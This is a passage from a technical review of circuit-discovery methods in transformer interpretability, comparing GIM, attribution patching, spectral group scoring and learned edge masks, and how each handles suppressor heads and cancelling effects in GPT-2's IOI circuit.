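The softmax adjustment makes equal contributions less likely to cancel. In the example with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the adjusted weights are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the same formula gives a gradient of 0.04 instead of 0.01. The adjustment can also reverse the gradient's sign. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and g values of 1, 2 and −1, the gradient for the first score changes from negative to positive.

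The division by 2 corrects double counting. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input X = 3 becomes a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180. The ordinary gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the full effect once through the query and once through the key, so halving it gives the correct value of 180.

Halving is correct only if the corruption changes both factors. If an edge enters only the query, the key doesn't change, so the ordinary gradient already gives the right change in the product. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other, and say that whether to estimate joint or individual effects depends on the causal question. GIM is based on the assumption that a change upstream affects all the interacting attention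 scores.

GIM had the highest CPR in the comparison for 10 of 11 model-task pairs. The exception was IOI in GPT-2 small, where exact patching of single edges scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24, even though exact patching ignores interactions completely. GIM takes about as much computation as EAP and far less than exact patching.

It is unclear how much of GIM's advantage comes from handling attention self-repair. Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately only on a related problem, scoring the importance of input tokens. One of their measures is how much the prediction weakens as they remove the highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes/no questions, GIM scores 0.59. The score drops to 0.09 without the halving and 0.37 without the fixed normalization, but only to 0.53 without the softmax adjustment. Removing that adjustment also made the least difference in most of their other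 comparisons.

GIM does not solve cancellation when a component's effect splits into several routes. Its gradient still sums the effects of all routes, although the corrections can make the sum nonzero. If a component adds 1 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 1 through the value input of a suppressive head, the ordinary gradient gives 0, while GIM halves the second effect and gives +0.5. The component then seems to raise the logit difference, even though corrupting it leaves the logit difference unchanged. Edin and colleagues do not report scores for heads 10.7 and 11.10.

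### Scoring groups of heads

The spectral method in *Beyond Patching* (2026) is meant to capture computation that several units carry out together. It does not measure an interaction in the sense above, because it never compares removing two heads with removing each alone. The method also takes its gradients from the intact model, where a redundant head may have little influence.

The paper tests small groups of heads jointly. It restricts the residual stream to a group's main directions and records the change in the logit difference. The group it labels specific to IOI raises the logit difference on that task by 0.67. This group includes Name Movers, S-Inhibition heads and a backup head, but neither negative head.

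A different group pairs head 10.7 with head 9.1 as heads specialised for comparing numbers. The pair raises the metric on the year-range task by 0.32 and lowers it on IOI by 0.50. The text of *Beyond Patching* describes the pair's effects outside number comparison as insignificant, but its table marks the IOI result as highly significant. One would expect head 10.7 to have a negative effect on IOI, although the test does not separate it from 9.1. Its apparent usefulness for year ranges is harder to reconcile with Zhang and Nanda's finding, using KL, that 10.7 was harmful on that task.

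### Learned masks

Methods that learn a mask avoid scoring edges one at a time. Each edge's mask value blends its corrupted activation (0) with its clean one (1), and gradient descent adjusts all the values together. In simplified form, the objective to minimise is

average KL from the full model + λ × number of edges kept

where λ is the price of an edge. Uniform gradient sampling and Edge Pruning both look for a sparse mask that preserves the model's output, although Edge Pruning sets a target for sparsity instead of a fixed price. At the end, each edge is either in the circuit or out of it.

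No rule about the sign of scores is necessary, because the objective depends on the output of the whole circuit. Given the other edges in the circuit, a suppressor stays if removing it would raise KL by more than the penalty for keeping it. A mask can therefore keep a suppressor that a rule based on signed scores would delete.

But the same objective rewards dropping a promoter and a suppressor that cancel. In the earlier network of B, C and N, removing both C and N leaves KL at zero and lowers the sparsity penalty by two edges. The best mask therefore keeps only B at any positive λ, until λ is so large that the penalty for keeping B exceeds the KL from removing it. ACDC kept all three parts when its threshold was low enough. Optimising all the edges together makes it more likely here that a cancelling pair is dropped, because the search can remove both at once.

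A mask is more likely to keep the pair if the two effects cancel on average but not on each prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on two prompts, and C adds 1 on both while N subtracts 0.5 on one and 1.5 on the other. Without the pair, the circuit's logit difference is 2.5 on one prompt and 3.5 on the other, and the average KL is about 0.006. The best mask then keeps both edges if λ is below about 0.003. Effects on tokens other than the two names would also make the mask more likely to keep the pair. Whether a mask retains suppressors depends on how sparse the researcher wants the circuit to be and how varied the prompts are.

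Learned masks have a similar weakness with OR gates. Either input preserves the output by itself, so the sparsest faithful circuit contains only one of them. Subnetwork Probing's result on the toy model is consistent with this, except that it also kept unnecessary nodes.

There is little direct evidence about negative heads. Conmy and colleagues write that both ACDC and Subnetwork Probing tend to miss the Negative Name Movers in IOI, but they describe individual circuits only from ACDC. Gu and colleagues describe one IOI circuit from a learned mask in more detail. They use EAP with a lenient threshold to discard the least important edges, then run Edge Pruning on the rest. The resulting circuit contains all four S-Inhibition heads. They call it complete, but do not say whether it contains either of the Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10.

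| Method, at about 94% sparsity | Agreement with hand-made circuit | Logit difference | KL | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not given | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The two masked circuits have logit differences close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the full model on similar prompts, while many signed circuits overshoot it. This could mean that the masked circuits keep the suppressors, or that they drop both the suppressors and promoters of about the same strength.

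The way Gu and colleagues combine the two methods may put suppressors at a disadvantage. They describe the EAP scores as absolute, but in an appendix they report that the scores are roughly normally distributed. They rescale the scores to between −1 and 1 and use them to set the mask's starting values. This range includes negative values, which suggests that the scores kept their signs at this stage. If higher scores give higher starting values, the strongest suppressors start closest to deletion, and training on the KL objective has to restore them.
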